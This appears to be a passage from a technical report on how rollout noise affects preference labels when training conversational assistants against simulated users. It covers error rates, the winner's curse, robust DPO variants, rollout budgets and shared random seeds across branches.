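Noise seems to be concentrated in a minority of tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which studied small coding models without simulated users, ran one model eight times on each of 128 tasks. The model never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. The reported variance implies that a single run on one of those 35 had a standard deviation of about 0.44, close to the 0.5 of a fair coin. The average over all 512 runs in one session had a standard error of only about one point.

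In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), comparisons between two models were stable across three complete runs. But agreement between runs on individual chat tasks was moderate, at about 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Developers can't solve this problem by keeping only prefixes whose continuations consistently end the same way. If the assistant fails after either reply, developers learn nothing from the pair. When the choice of reply does matter, the outcome could often go either way.

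Researchers tend to be more careful about noise in their tests than in their labels. Lattimer and colleagues found that τ-bench scores were unstable with only 115 test conversations, so they ran that test ten times and averaged the scores. But in their training data, they used a single successful path to decide which replies count as good.

### How often the label is wrong

Let A be the branch with the higher value, and let the gap be the difference between the values of A and B. Write σA and σB for the standard deviations of a single rollout's score in the two branches. Averaging n independent rollouts divides each variance by n, and the variances of independent quantities add up when one subtracts them. The measured difference between the two averages therefore has

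mean = gap

standard deviation = √(σA² + σB²) / √n

The label is correct when this difference is above zero. If the difference follows a normal distribution, the chance of that is

P(correct label) = Φ( gap · √n / √(σA² + σB²) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so Φ(0) is one half and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

Take a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in both branches. With one rollout each, the number inside Φ is 0.1 / 0.424 = 0.236, and the chance of a correct label is 59%. About 41% of labels are wrong. With three rollouts the number grows by a factor of √3 to 0.408, and 34% are still wrong. Other gaps give very different rates:

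| True gap | Wrong labels, one rollout per branch | Wrong labels, three rollouts per branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 49% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 0.7% |

The standard deviation of rollout scores can be well above 0.3. If rollouts score only 0 or 1, it is √(p(1 − p)) for a success rate p, which is above 0.45 for any rate between 30% and 70%.

Such scores can also tie. In the tokenizing example, 70% of continuations succeed after the question and 55% after the immediate code. Comparing one rollout from each branch gives a correct label in 31.5% of comparisons (0.70 × 0.45), a wrong one in 16.5% (0.30 × 0.55), and a tie in the other 52%. If the developer drops the ties, about a third of the remaining labels are wrong.

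The formula assumes that the rollouts in one branch are independent of those in the other. If a developer gives both branches the same hidden goal or random seed, they are no longer independent, and part of the variation may cancel when one branch's result is subtracted from the other's.

When two replies differ in quality by only 0.01, training on the worse one does almost no direct harm. But DPO still gives the wrong label full weight, so the assistant can learn something irrelevant, such as a habit of phrasing from the reply that was preferred by chance.

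### Why the winner looks better than it is

Choosing the branch with the higher measured score also makes the measured gap between chosen and rejected replies too large on average, because the chosen branch is more likely to have had good luck and the rejected one bad luck. Economists call this the winner's curse.

The size of the effect is easy to work out when the two branches are equally good. Let s be the standard error of each branch's average, that is, σ/√n. The difference between the averages then has mean zero and standard deviation s√2. After labelling, though, the developer always subtracts the lower score from the higher one, and so records the absolute value of the difference. For a normal distribution with mean zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, which gives

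average recorded gap = s√2 · √(2/π) = 2s/√π ≈ 1.13s

If rollout scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each branch gets three rollouts, the standard error of a branch's average score is 0.17, and two equally good branches will appear to differ by 0.20 on average. The gap is larger when the best and worst are chosen from several candidates. With four equally good candidates, the highest and lowest averages differ by about 2.06 standard errors, or 0.36.

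When the true gap is 0.1, the recorded gap in the same setting averages 0.21. The chosen replies are actually better by only about 0.03 on average, because 34% of them are the worse reply.

Requiring a minimum gap between branch scores doesn't protect much against labels set by chance. Baruch and colleagues keep a pair only if the scores differ by at least 0.1. If the scores of single rollouts had a standard deviation of 0.3 and each branch got one rollout, 81% of pairs with no true gap would pass this rule. For pairs with a true gap of 0.1, the rule would lower the share of wrong labels from 41% to 39%. A threshold has to be large compared with the noise to help much, and a threshold that large discards most of the data.

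Wu and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of CollabLLM's training scores for chosen and rejected replies. Each score is already an average over three rollouts. The last column below, calculated from those means, shows how much noise a single rollout would need for chance alone to produce the whole difference between chosen and rejected replies, if the two candidates were always equally good.

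| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Noise that would suffice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 0.312 ± 0.104 | 0.246 ± 0.113 | 0.066 | 0.10 |
| Code | 0.494 ± 0.621 | 0.207 ± 0.763 | 0.287 | 0.44 |
| Maths | 0.863 ± 0.524 | 0.547 ± 0.502 | 0.316 | 0.49 |

Noise of this size is quite plausible for code and maths, since much of the score depends on whether the final answer works. With more than two candidates per turn, even less noise would be enough. The labels can't all be chance, because the model trained on them became far more interactive, which random labels would be unlikely to cause. But the means alone can't show how much of the 0.287 for code is a real difference between the replies.

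Both standard deviations for code, including the ± 0.621, are measured across replies in different conversations (about 2,600 turns from 500 coding conversations), so they include differences in task difficulty. They don't isolate the missing noise, so the result of putting them into the formula, about 39% wrong labels, would be unreliable.

Differences in task difficulty could produce the spread in the table even if there were no rollout noise and every label were right. If the chosen replies always scored 1.1 on the easy half of the tasks and −0.1 on the hard half, the result would be about 0.5 ± 0.6, almost exactly what the table shows. Both branches of a pair start from the same prefix, so task difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out in the difference between them.

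*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same distinction for benchmarks. The total variance of a model's scores is the sum of *data noise*, from some questions being harder than others, and *prediction noise*, from the model answering the same question differently. Sampling more answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise. The spreads in the CollabLLM data contain both. To separate them, a developer needs the scores of individual rollouts, and can then measure how far each branch's three scores lie from their average.

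### Winning more often without being better

In the cases so far, noise makes the better branch win less often, but still more than half the time, so with enough pairs DPO would learn the right preference from the majority. This holds when the noise is normally distributed, but may not hold for other distributions.

Suppose reply A asks the user a question and always leads to code that passes 60% of the tests, for a score of 0.6. Reply B guesses what the user wants. The guess is right with probability 0.55, and the code then passes every test and scores 1. Otherwise it scores 0. B's average score is 0.55, so A is better on average. But with one rollout per branch, B wins whenever its guess is right, which is 55% of the time.

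Three rollouts make a wrong preference for B slightly more likely. B's average beats 0.6 if at least two of the three guesses are right, which happens 57% of the time. With nine rollouts, B needs at least six right guesses, so the better branch wins most comparisons.

| Rollouts per branch | B wins if the guess is right in | B wins | What the normal formula predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 55% | 46% |
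| 3 | at least 2 of 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 9 | at least 6 of 9 | 36% | 38% |

Collecting more pairs with one rollout per branch doesn't correct this. If B wins a share p of many such comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when the term inside the logistic function equals log(p / (1 − p)) in B's favour. For p = 0.55 that is +0.20, and training on a million pairs only brings the assistant closer to that value. With nine rollouts per branch, the same calculation gives −0.57, which favours A.

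The error therefore comes from rollout noise. Averaging several rollouts within each branch removes it, but averaging over more pairs does not. The error would look just like bias to a developer who keeps adding single-rollout pairs, even though every simulated user behaved realistically.

When every rollout scores 0 or 1 and the developer compares one rollout from each branch, branch A wins more often than branch B exactly when A succeeds more often. If pA and pB are the branches' success rates, the difference between their winning rates is pA(1 − pB) − pB(1 − pA) = pA − pB. When scores have more than two levels, the branch that wins more often can have the lower average score if one branch's outcomes vary more than the other's. A reply that usually turns out slightly better but occasionally ends in disaster wins nearly every single-rollout comparison, however bad the disasters are. Likewise,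 a reply that is usually slightly worse but occasionally saves the user a great deal of work nearly always loses.

### Training on score differences instead

REFUEL instead uses least-squares fitting, which estimates the average difference in score. In the example, B's score minus A's is +0.4 in 55% of comparisons and −0.6 in 45%, so the true average difference is 0.55 × 0.4 − 0.45 × 0.6 = −0.05, which favours A. With one rollout per branch, this method relies on the assistant generalizing across similar prefixes.

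The winner's curse doesn't arise if the developer picks the two replies before seeing any scores. Gao and colleagues sample exactly two replies and keep only the sign of the difference between their scores, so good and bad luck cancel over many pairs. If they sampled eight, kept the best and the worst, and fitted the difference between those two scores, they would be training on a gap exaggerated by luck.

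Using differences also cancels out task difficulty, which accounts for most of the spread in the CollabLLM scores. In an approximate analysis of one training step, Gao and colleagues show that the second reply's score acts as a baseline for the first, which reduces the variance of the update. The difference still contains the noise of both rollouts. If each branch's score has a standard deviation of 0.3, a single target for a true gap of 0.1 is typically off by about 0.42, and squared error gives extreme scores a lot of weight.

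Gao and colleagues tested whether this advantage shows up in practice by training several baselines that share a data recipe but differ in the loss. In the most relevant recipe, the assistant writes two replies at some turn of a stored dialogue and continues both to the end with the simulated user. They trained one model on this data with DPO and another with REBEL, the single-turn regression method that REFUEL extends. The other recipes compare only the last replies, with no conversation after them. The table gives the average percentage of comparisons that each model won against the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct over five turns.

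| Data recipe | Regression (REBEL) | DPO | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts after stored turns | 54.18 | 52.72 | +1.46 |
| Last replies, stored turns | 51.52 | 51.64 | −0.12 |
| Last replies, everything stored | 46.72 | 45.76 | +0.96 |
| Last replies, new turns with the simulated user | 54.24 | 53.68 | +0.56 |

Regression's lead is largest where there are rollouts, as expected if it helps by averaging out rollout noise. But all four differences are tiny. With 500 test dialogues, each percentage again has a standard error of about 2.2 points at a single turn. Both models faced the same opening requests, which makes the comparison more precise than one between separate sets of requests. Wang finds that on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models on the same questions is about as large as the variance of one model's score. If that holds here, the difference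 at one turn also has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

Averaging over five turns lowers the standard error to about 1.0 points if the turns are independent, and doesn't lower it if they are perfectly correlated. Regression's average lead of 1.46 points over DPO is therefore between 0.7 and 1.5 standard errors. Most of that lead comes from the fifth turn, where regression leads by 5.4 points. At the second turn, DPO leads by 1.4 points.

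These standard errors leave out the variation between training runs, which can easily amount to a point. The two losses also differ in more than how they handle noise, because only regression uses the size of the gap. The baselines lack a comparison on the full REFUEL recipe, where the assistant also produces the earlier turns with the simulated user. The mathematical case for regression is good, but the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts it. A convincing test would need several training runs of each method and rewards with lopsided noise like that in the example above.

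### DPO variants for noisy labels

Another approach keeps the binary labels and changes the loss to allow for mistakes. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that someone has reversed each label at random with the same probability ε, which is below one half. Write L(w, l) for the ordinary DPO loss with the recorded label and L(l, w) for the loss with the label turned round. Their robust loss is

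robust loss = [ (1 − ε) · L(w, l) − ε · L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random reversals, this loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, which swaps the two losses. The wrong-label terms cancel, leaving the correct-label loss multiplied by (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε removes that factor.

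In a simplified model of the assistant, Chowdhury and colleagues show that training with the correction needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as training with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That is about 29 times as many pairs in the one-rollout example, where 41% of labels are wrong, and about 10 times as many with three rollouts, where 34% are wrong.

In each update, the robust loss also adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight that DPO gives a pair. With ε at 0.4, that adds 2 to a weight that otherwise lies between 0 and 1. Each update therefore pushes the assistant much harder towards every recorded winner, including the false ones, so the method relies on true winners outnumbering false ones. An earlier variant, conservative DPO, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other, which keeps the assistant's confidence in any label from rising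 above 1 − ε.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these methods on film reviews. GPT-2-large, a small language model, continued the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true scores, which were higher for positive reviews. They then reversed 40% of the preference labels at random. After 1,000 training steps on the noisy labels, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99. DPO on clean labels also averaged 0.99.

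Robust DPO improved a Llama-2 model's win rate by 51% over its starting point on Anthropic's dialogue dataset with ε set to 0.1, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

Rollout noise differs from the random label reversals in the film-review experiment because its error rate depends on the gap between the branches' true scores. With one rollout per branch and a standard deviation of 0.3, the share of wrong labels runs from 49% for a gap of 0.01 to 8% for a gap of 0.6, so no single ε fits both. Chowdhury and colleagues also removed all pairs whose true scores differed by 0.1 or less before reversing any labels, to start from clean data. In branch comparison, most of the wrong labels would be in those pairs, and a developer can't remove those pairs because the true gaps are unknown.

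The error rate ε can also exceed one half. When one reply is reliable and the other is a gamble, as in the example of the guessed code, single rollouts give the wrong label 55% of the time. The robust loss relies on most labels being right, so it would push the assistant further towards the worse reply.

Adding a noise correction to ordinary DPO also risks correcting the same noise twice, because DPO already allows for inconsistent labels. It models each label as a random draw in which the better reply's chance of winning rises with the gap between the two replies, along a logistic curve. Labels from noisy rollouts follow almost the same pattern if the noise is normal and equally large everywhere, since the normal cumulative distribution function, Φ, has nearly the same shape as the logistic function.

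In that case the noise is even informative, because labels are more consistent when the gap is larger, so DPO can recover the relative sizes of the gaps from how often each kind of reply wins. Without noise, every label for the same two replies would agree, and the loss would keep falling as the assistant's preference grew without limit. Setting ε to 0.41 because 41% of labels are wrong would treat this useful inconsistency as an error to correct.

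The match no longer holds when some branches are noisier than others. With a gap of 0.1, the better reply wins 59% of single-rollout comparisons if both standard deviations are 0.3, and 76% if both are 0.1. DPO would learn a much stronger preference in the second case, although the advantage is the same.

Some later methods drop the single error rate. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the probability that one reply beats the other as uncertain and trains the assistant to do well even if that probability is somewhat unfavourable. This suits branch comparison better, since a developer with several rollouts can see that some pairs are more doubtful than others. Robustness to noise can also refer to poor-quality text. One experiment in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) studies such text in the training stage before DPO and leaves the preference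 data unchanged, so it doesn't address wrong labels.

All these methods were built for data that contain only labels, such as a person's choice between two answers. A developer who runs rollouts also has the scores. With three rollouts per branch, there are nine ways to pair a score from one branch with a score from the other, and the share of pairings that a reply wins could serve as a graded label. That label would show which comparisons are doubtful, but in the example with the guessed code, the worse reply would still win 55% of the pairings on average. To get that case right, the developer has to average the scores before comparing them, or fit their differences.

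## How many rollouts each branch needs

The number of rollouts each branch needs depends on the gap between the branches' average scores, how much scores vary between rollouts, how many wrong labels the developer can tolerate, and how the labels are used in training. If the gap is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, one reliable label can take from 30 to more than 100 rollouts per branch. If the labels only have to be right on average over thousands of similar pairs, running a handful of rollouts per branch on more pairs is often a better use of the same computation.

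### The number for one reliable label

The formula for the chance of a correct label also works in reverse, to find how many rollouts a given error rate requires. A developer who accepts 10% wrong labels needs the number inside Φ to reach 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below that point. For 5% it has to reach 1.64. Call this target z. With n rollouts per branch and single-rollout standard deviations σA and σB, that means

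gap · √n / √(σA² + σB²) = z

and solving for n gives

n = z² (σA² + σB²) / gap²

If the gap is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3 in both branches, the two variances add up to 0.18, and dividing by the squared gap, 0.01, gives 18. Multiplying by z² gives about 30 rollouts per branch for 10% wrong labels and 49 for 5%. Scores of 0 or 1 are noisier. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the variances are 0.24 and 0.25, so the same gap takes 81 rollouts per branch for 10% wrong labels and 133 for 5%.

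| Scores | Gap | Rollouts per branch, 10% wrong | Rollouts per branch, 5% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 | 6 |
| Standard deviation 0.3 | 0.1 | 30 | 49 |
| Standard deviation 0.3 | 0.05 | 119 | 195 |
| 0 or 1, success rates 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 81 | 133 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of rollouts each branch needs. The formula takes the gap as input, but the developer doesn't know it yet. The usual solution, also used in planning medical trials, is to enter the smallest gap that would matter. If one reply is better by only 0.02, choosing the other makes almost no difference to users.

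Published systems use far fewer rollouts than this. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula implies that the smallest gap a design can label with at most 10% errors is 0.54 with one rollout per branch and 0.31 with three. Raising CollabLLM's three rollouts per branch to 30 would take up to 120 simulated user messages and 120 further replies for each pair, ten times as many as now.

### Learning from labels that are often wrong

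Training can still work with one to three rollouts per branch because it combines labels from many pairs. Suppose a developer compares 1,000 similar pairs, each with a gap of 0.1, using one rollout per branch. About 590 labels are right and 410 wrong, give or take 16, so the majority is almost certain to favour the better kind of reply. If the developer averages the score differences, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.013.

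This depends on the pairs sharing a feature that the assistant can pick up, such as each request leaving out a choice that changes the code. If the labels are binary, it also depends on the noise being roughly symmetric.

Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008), in *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*, saw the same tolerance in two control problems, balancing a pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill. They used rollouts to label the best action in many situations and trained a small neural network on the labels. In the car problem, they often got good controllers even when their test for accepting a label allowed an error probability of up to 50%. They suggest that the network smooths over some wrong labels and that the two problems have little randomness, though only the smoothing would carry over to conversations.

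In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained language models to solve maths problems step by step. At each step, they had the model finish the problem several times from there and used the share of correct answers as the value of that point. They tried 1, 3 and 9 continuations per step with a model of 1.1 billion parameters. Small numbers worked, but accuracy rose with every increase. Nine continuations made each round of training slower, but the model improved so much more per round that training took less time overall.

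The success of REFUEL and CollabLLM therefore doesn't show that extra rollouts are a waste. But the maths experiment doesn't settle whether they help in conversations, because it has no user and a correct answer is easy to check. No published experiment appears to vary the number of rollouts per branch with simulated users and then measure how well the trained assistant performs. Such an experiment would have to hold the total number of rollouts fixed, so an assistant trained with nine rollouts per branch would learn from fewer pairs than one trained with three.

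### More pairs or more rollouts per pair

A simple model shows what such an experiment might find. Suppose the developer wants to know the average gap between two kinds of reply, such as asking and answering immediately, over some class of requests. The true gap differs from one prefix to the next, with standard deviation τ, and a single rollout's score has standard deviation σ in both branches. With m pairs and n rollouts per branch, the average measured gap has

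variance = (τ² + 2σ²/n) / m

Each pair costs 2n rollouts plus a fixed amount c, the cost of producing the shared prefix and the two replies, counted in rollouts. A budget of B rollouts therefore pays for m = B / (c + 2n) pairs, and the variance becomes

variance = (τ² + 2σ²/n)(c + 2n) / B = (τ²c + 4σ² + 2τ²n + 2σ²c/n) / B

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on n. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

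best n = (σ/τ) √c

With σ = 0.3, τ = 0.15 and c = 4, the best n is 2 × 2 = 4. The table shows what a budget of 12,000 rollouts would allow.

| Rollouts per branch | Pairs | Standard error of the average gap | Wrong labels for a pair with a gap of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0101 | 41% |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.0087 | 37% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.0082 | 32% |
| 8 | 600 | 0.0087 | 25% |
| 30 | 187 | 0.0123 | 10% |

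Four rollouts per branch give the best estimate of the average but still mislabel a third of the pairs. Thirty rollouts per branch give good individual labels but the worst estimate of the average, because the developer sees so few different conversations. Any number from two to eight estimates the average nearly as well as four, so a rough guess at σ and τ is enough. A developer can get that guess from a pilot with, say, 50 prefixes and ten rollouts per branch. The spread of scores within a branch gives σ, and subtracting 2σ²/10 from the variance of the 50 measured gaps gives τ².

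The fixed amount of generation per pair, c, depends on the system. CollabLLM takes each new prefix from a continuation it has already simulated, so a pair requires little generation beyond its two replies, and c is around 1. If σ is twice τ, the best n is then 2, close to the 3 that CollabLLM uses. In REFUEL, the conversation before the branching point averages one turn, the same as a rollout. Adding the two replies brings c to about 3, and the best n is then 3 or 4 for the same ratio. REFUEL's single rollout would be best only if gaps varied more between prefixes than scores vary between rollouts.

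*Analysis of Classification-based Policy Iteration Algorithms* (Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos, 2016) reaches a compatible result without assuming that the goal is to estimate an average. It studies a learner that runs M rollouts for each action in each of N situations. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the error from seeing only some situations shrinks like 1/√N, and the bound on the error from noisy rollouts shrinks like 1/√(MN). Adding situations therefore reduces both bounds, while adding rollouts per situation reduces only the second.

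Their learner weights each mistake by the value it loses, so confusing two nearly equal actions hardly counts. They contrast this with an earlier analysis of learners that count every mistake equally, whose bound gets worse without limit as the smallest gap in value between actions approaches zero.

DPO is closer to a learner that counts every mistake equally, and the simple model fails worst with binary labels. In the best case, where gaps and noise are both normally distributed and the average gap is small, the best n stays the same and training on labels takes about 57% more pairs than training on score differences. When the noise is lopsided, as in the example of the guessed code, a developer who follows the formula and adds pairs instead of rollouts only trains the assistant more strongly toward the worse reply.

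Binary labels can mislead even without noise, and more rollouts don't fix this. If asking is slightly worse than answering in 60% of prefixes and much better in the other 40%, most labels favour answering, although asking is better on average.

The model also treats all pairs as independent, but pairs from the same conversation are not, because turns that share a hidden goal tend to have similar gaps. New goals can be scarce, since each one needs a specification and a way to score the result. Once a developer has used them all, new pairs mostly revisit the same goals, and it becomes better to run more rollouts per branch than to add pairs. Kazemnejad and colleagues make a related argument for maths, where hard problems with checkable answers are rare. At the same accuracy on the training problems, their method did better on new problems than the alternatives they tested.

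### Adding rollouts where the comparison is close

Keeping wrong labels to 5% takes two rollouts per branch when the gap is 0.6 and 49 when it is 0.1. If a developer runs 49 per branch for every pair, most of the rollouts on easy pairs are wasted. The developer can use fewer rollouts by starting every pair with a few and adding more only where the result is still in doubt.

Suppose each branch gets four rollouts, their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the developer stops if the two branches' averages differ by more than 0.35 (1.64 standard errors). The developer will stop at this stage 88% of the time for a pair with a true gap of 0.6, but only 14% of the time for a pair with a true gap of 0.1. Nearly all the further rollouts therefore go to the pair with the smaller gap.

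Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis tested this idea in their control problems. An earlier method had given every situation the same number of rollouts. They noticed that most of those rollouts went to situations where the actions were equally good or nearly so, and others went to situations where one action was clearly better long before the rollouts ran out. Their version keeps a pool of situations, adds rollouts to one at a time, and removes a situation as soon as one action is clearly ahead. It produced equally good controllers with up to ten times fewer rollouts.

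Their test for "clearly ahead" uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about scores except their range. For two replies scored between 0 and 1, it accepts a label with error probability at most δ when

measured gap ≥ √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

This method is safe against lopsided scores but requires many rollouts. With δ = 0.1, a measured gap of 0.1 is enough only after 461 rollouts per branch, while the normal formula requires 81 even with scores of 0 or 1. The guarantee also covers only one check. A developer who checks after every rollout is more likely to find a large enough gap by chance, so it is better to plan a few checks in advance and divide δ among them.

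A developer with more than two candidate replies can also save rollouts by dropping weak candidates early. Finding the best of several options with random payoffs in a limited number of trials is called *best-arm identification*. In *Rollout Allocation Strategies for Classification-based Policy Iteration*, Gabillon, Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh use a method called successive rejects, which drops the option with the lowest average after each phase and splits the next phase's rollouts among the rest. With four replies and 60 rollouts, it drops one reply after each has had 9 rollouts and another after the remaining three have had 12 each. The last two get 18 each, compared with 15 under an even split.

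In their control problems, this helped most at moderate rollout budgets, because both methods chose badly with very few rollouts and well with very many. The advantage grew with the number of options. With only two replies, successive rejects can't drop one before the end, so it is the same as an equal split, and the only way to save rollouts is to move them between prefixes.

Some prefixes don't need any rollouts. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a maths solution barely change the chance of success. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes PROVER, a method for assistants that carry out tasks with tools. PROVER uses a language model to compare successful and failed attempts at a task and pick a short stretch of a successful one that probably matters. It then runs eight continuations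 from just before the stretch and eight from just after it. If the continuations from after the stretch succeed more often, the assistant gets extra reward for the steps in it.

The PROVER experiments used household tasks in a text game, a simulated web shop and questions that require searching. The table gives average success for two sizes of assistant.

| Training method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
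| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| Same, with PROVER's extra rollouts spent on more full attempts | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Extra rollouts on one chosen stretch gained four to five points, but about the same number spread over whole attempts gained nothing. When Jung and colleagues picked the stretch at random for the larger assistant, the average was 59.7%, so the choice of stretch accounts for the gain. None of the three tasks has a simulated user, but a language model could pick out the consequential replies in a conversation the same way.

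Eight continuations still give a noisy estimate. If the success rate is 25% both before and after a stretch of steps, the estimated change is positive 39% of the time by chance. In those cases the reward averages 0.22, even though the steps didn't change the success rate.

### What happens to the pairs that stay unclear

Some pairs will remain unclear after any practical number of rollouts. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008), in *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*, point out that this is unavoidable when the best action changes gradually from one situation to another, because the gap in value between the actions is zero at the point where the best one changes. For example, an assistant should ask a question when a request is vague enough and answer when it is clear enough, so there must be some requests in between where either reply does equally well.

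Dropping these pairs saves computation and removes the labels most likely to be wrong. But the remaining pairs are mostly extreme cases, such as very vague or fully specified requests. They don't show the assistant where asking stops being worthwhile, so it has to infer that point from examples on either side.

Replies that lead to unpredictable conversations have noisier scores, so their pairs stay unclear for longer and are dropped more often, even when the average gap is large enough to matter. In the control problems, a rule for discarding unpromising situations did not improve results further, and Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis warn that such a rule can leave large areas without examples.

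Giving unclear pairs less weight avoids some of this. A developer who trains on score differences doesn't need a separate weighting rule, because a measured gap near zero already trains the assistant to treat the two replies alike. With DPO, the developer can multiply each pair's loss by a weight that grows with the measured gap relative to its standard error. Close cases then stay in the data, though they still have less influence than their share of the pairs.

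Stopping early also distorts the measured gaps. Under the four-rollout rule above, pairs with a true gap of 0.1 that stop at the first check have an average measured gap of 0.34, because a pair stops there only if chance has made its measured gap large. If the other pairs get 12 more rollouts per branch, the average across both groups is still about 0.125. This hardly matters for binary labels. A developer who trains on the differences should use the early rollouts only to decide which pairs need more, and measure the gap with new ones.

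### Branching at chosen user messages

DIVERT, the method in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, tests customer-service assistants by branching conversations at the user's messages within a fixed budget. The program saves the complete state of a conversation before each user message. A language model picks the message whose replacement would change the assistant's behaviour most, then writes three alternatives that keep the user's intent. The program continues from the alternative least similar to the original.

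With 12 conversations per task, eight complete ones and four such branches revealed 16.2 failures per 100,000 tokens that the assistant wrote, compared with 13.6 for 12 complete conversations. Much of the gain came from not repeating the beginnings. When the program branched at the chosen points but let the simulated user reply normally, it found 15.1 failures per 100,000 tokens, but it found failures in fewer tasks than complete conversations did (75 compared with 78). With the unusual replies, it found failures in 81 tasks.

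DIVERT is suited to finding failures, but its conversations don't give a reliable estimate of a branch's value. That value is an average over the messages a user would ordinarily send, and DIVERT deliberately chooses unusual ones. If one user in twenty refuses to answer a clarifying question, but half the rollouts begin with a refusal, refusals are counted ten times too often and asking the question looks worse than it is. A developer could correct this by weighting each rollout by how common its user message is, if the simulated user's probabilities are available.

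Branching later with ordinary user messages doesn't have this problem, but the endings are no longer independent. In DACT, the system for training a counsellor, the nine later replies that help determine a reply's value follow only three different client answers. If half of a rollout's variance comes from the client's answer, then

variance = (half of σ²)/3 + (half of σ²)/9 = σ²/4.5

so the nine endings are worth 4.5 independent rollouts. They may still be good value, since they take less text than nine separate continuations. The n in the sample-size formula, however, counts independent rollouts.

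Generating less text doesn't always save time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes TreePO, which arranges rollouts in a tree so that the model processes each shared beginning only once. But in the household tasks that Jung and colleagues used, another tree method generated 35% less text per training step than ordinary reinforcement learning and took more than twice as long. They attribute the delay to creating branches one at a time and restoring the saved states.

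### The window as a second budget

With a fixed budget of simulated turns, longer rollouts mean fewer rollouts. With 12 turns per branch, a developer can run 12 rollouts of one turn, six of two turns or four of three turns. If the standard deviation of a score stays at 0.3, the standard error of the measured gap between two branches is 0.12 with one-turn rollouts, 0.17 with two-turn rollouts and 0.21 with three-turn rollouts. Longer conversations can also go in more directions, which may raise the standard deviation. Even if it doesn't, doubling the rollout length makes labels more reliable only if the gap grows by a factor of more than √2.

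A short window leaves out later effects of the reply, and more rollouts can't recover them. Gabillon (2014) describes the choice of rollout length as a trade-off between bias and variance, and the bounds from Lazaric and colleagues cover both. In their setting, each reward counts for less than the previous one by a constant factor, so the error from stopping early shrinks by that factor with each added step. The bound on the noise grows with rollout length but levels off.

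A conversation scored only at its end has no such guarantee. In the tokenizing example, the turn where the assistant finally writes the code can reverse the label, while the next turn may only add a thank-you.

Wu and colleagues trained versions of CollabLLM with windows of 1, 2 and 3 on the document task, and others that scored only the immediate reply. The versions that looked ahead produced better documents, shorter conversations and more interactive replies, and longer windows generally helped. The team chose a window of 2 as the best balance between these gains and the extra simulation they required. For the tokenizing request, the question's advantage over the immediate code was especially large at windows of 2 and 3.

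The comparison covers one task, in which the simulated user starts out vague and gives more detail when asked. It supports looking ahead by a turn or two, but doesn't establish whether adding a third turn is better than running 50% more rollouts at two turns. Another reason to prefer short windows is that errors in the simulated user have less time to build up.

Before paying for the full data set, a developer can test the planned window on a small sample of perhaps 50 prefixes, running many rollouts of each at that window and again with one more turn. If the average gap and the clear winners stay the same, the extra turn mainly adds cost, and the money is better spent on new prefixes. If the winners change, the shorter window is measuring the wrong thing, and more rollouts won't fix that.

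## Which parts of the simulated user to hold fixed across branches

A developer can also get a more precise comparison from the same number of rollouts by using the same simulated user in both branches. Otherwise, one branch may get a patient user with an easy goal and the other an impatient user with a hard one, and much of the measured gap would come from the users. This is an example of *common random numbers*, the general technique of using the same random draws in two simulations.

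### Why shared luck reduces noise

For the scores A and B of one rollout in each branch,

variance of (A − B) = σA² + σB² − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the two scores tend to be high together and low together. Independent rollouts have a covariance of zero, which is why the earlier formulas left it out. If both branches have standard deviation σ and the correlation between their scores is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 halves both the variance and the number of rollouts needed. For a gap of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.3 and 10% wrong labels, each branch needs 15 rollouts instead of 30.

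When branches share simulated users, each branch still gets an ordinary random sample of them. Sharing only changes which rollouts the developer compares with each other, so it doesn't change the branch values or reduce simulator bias.

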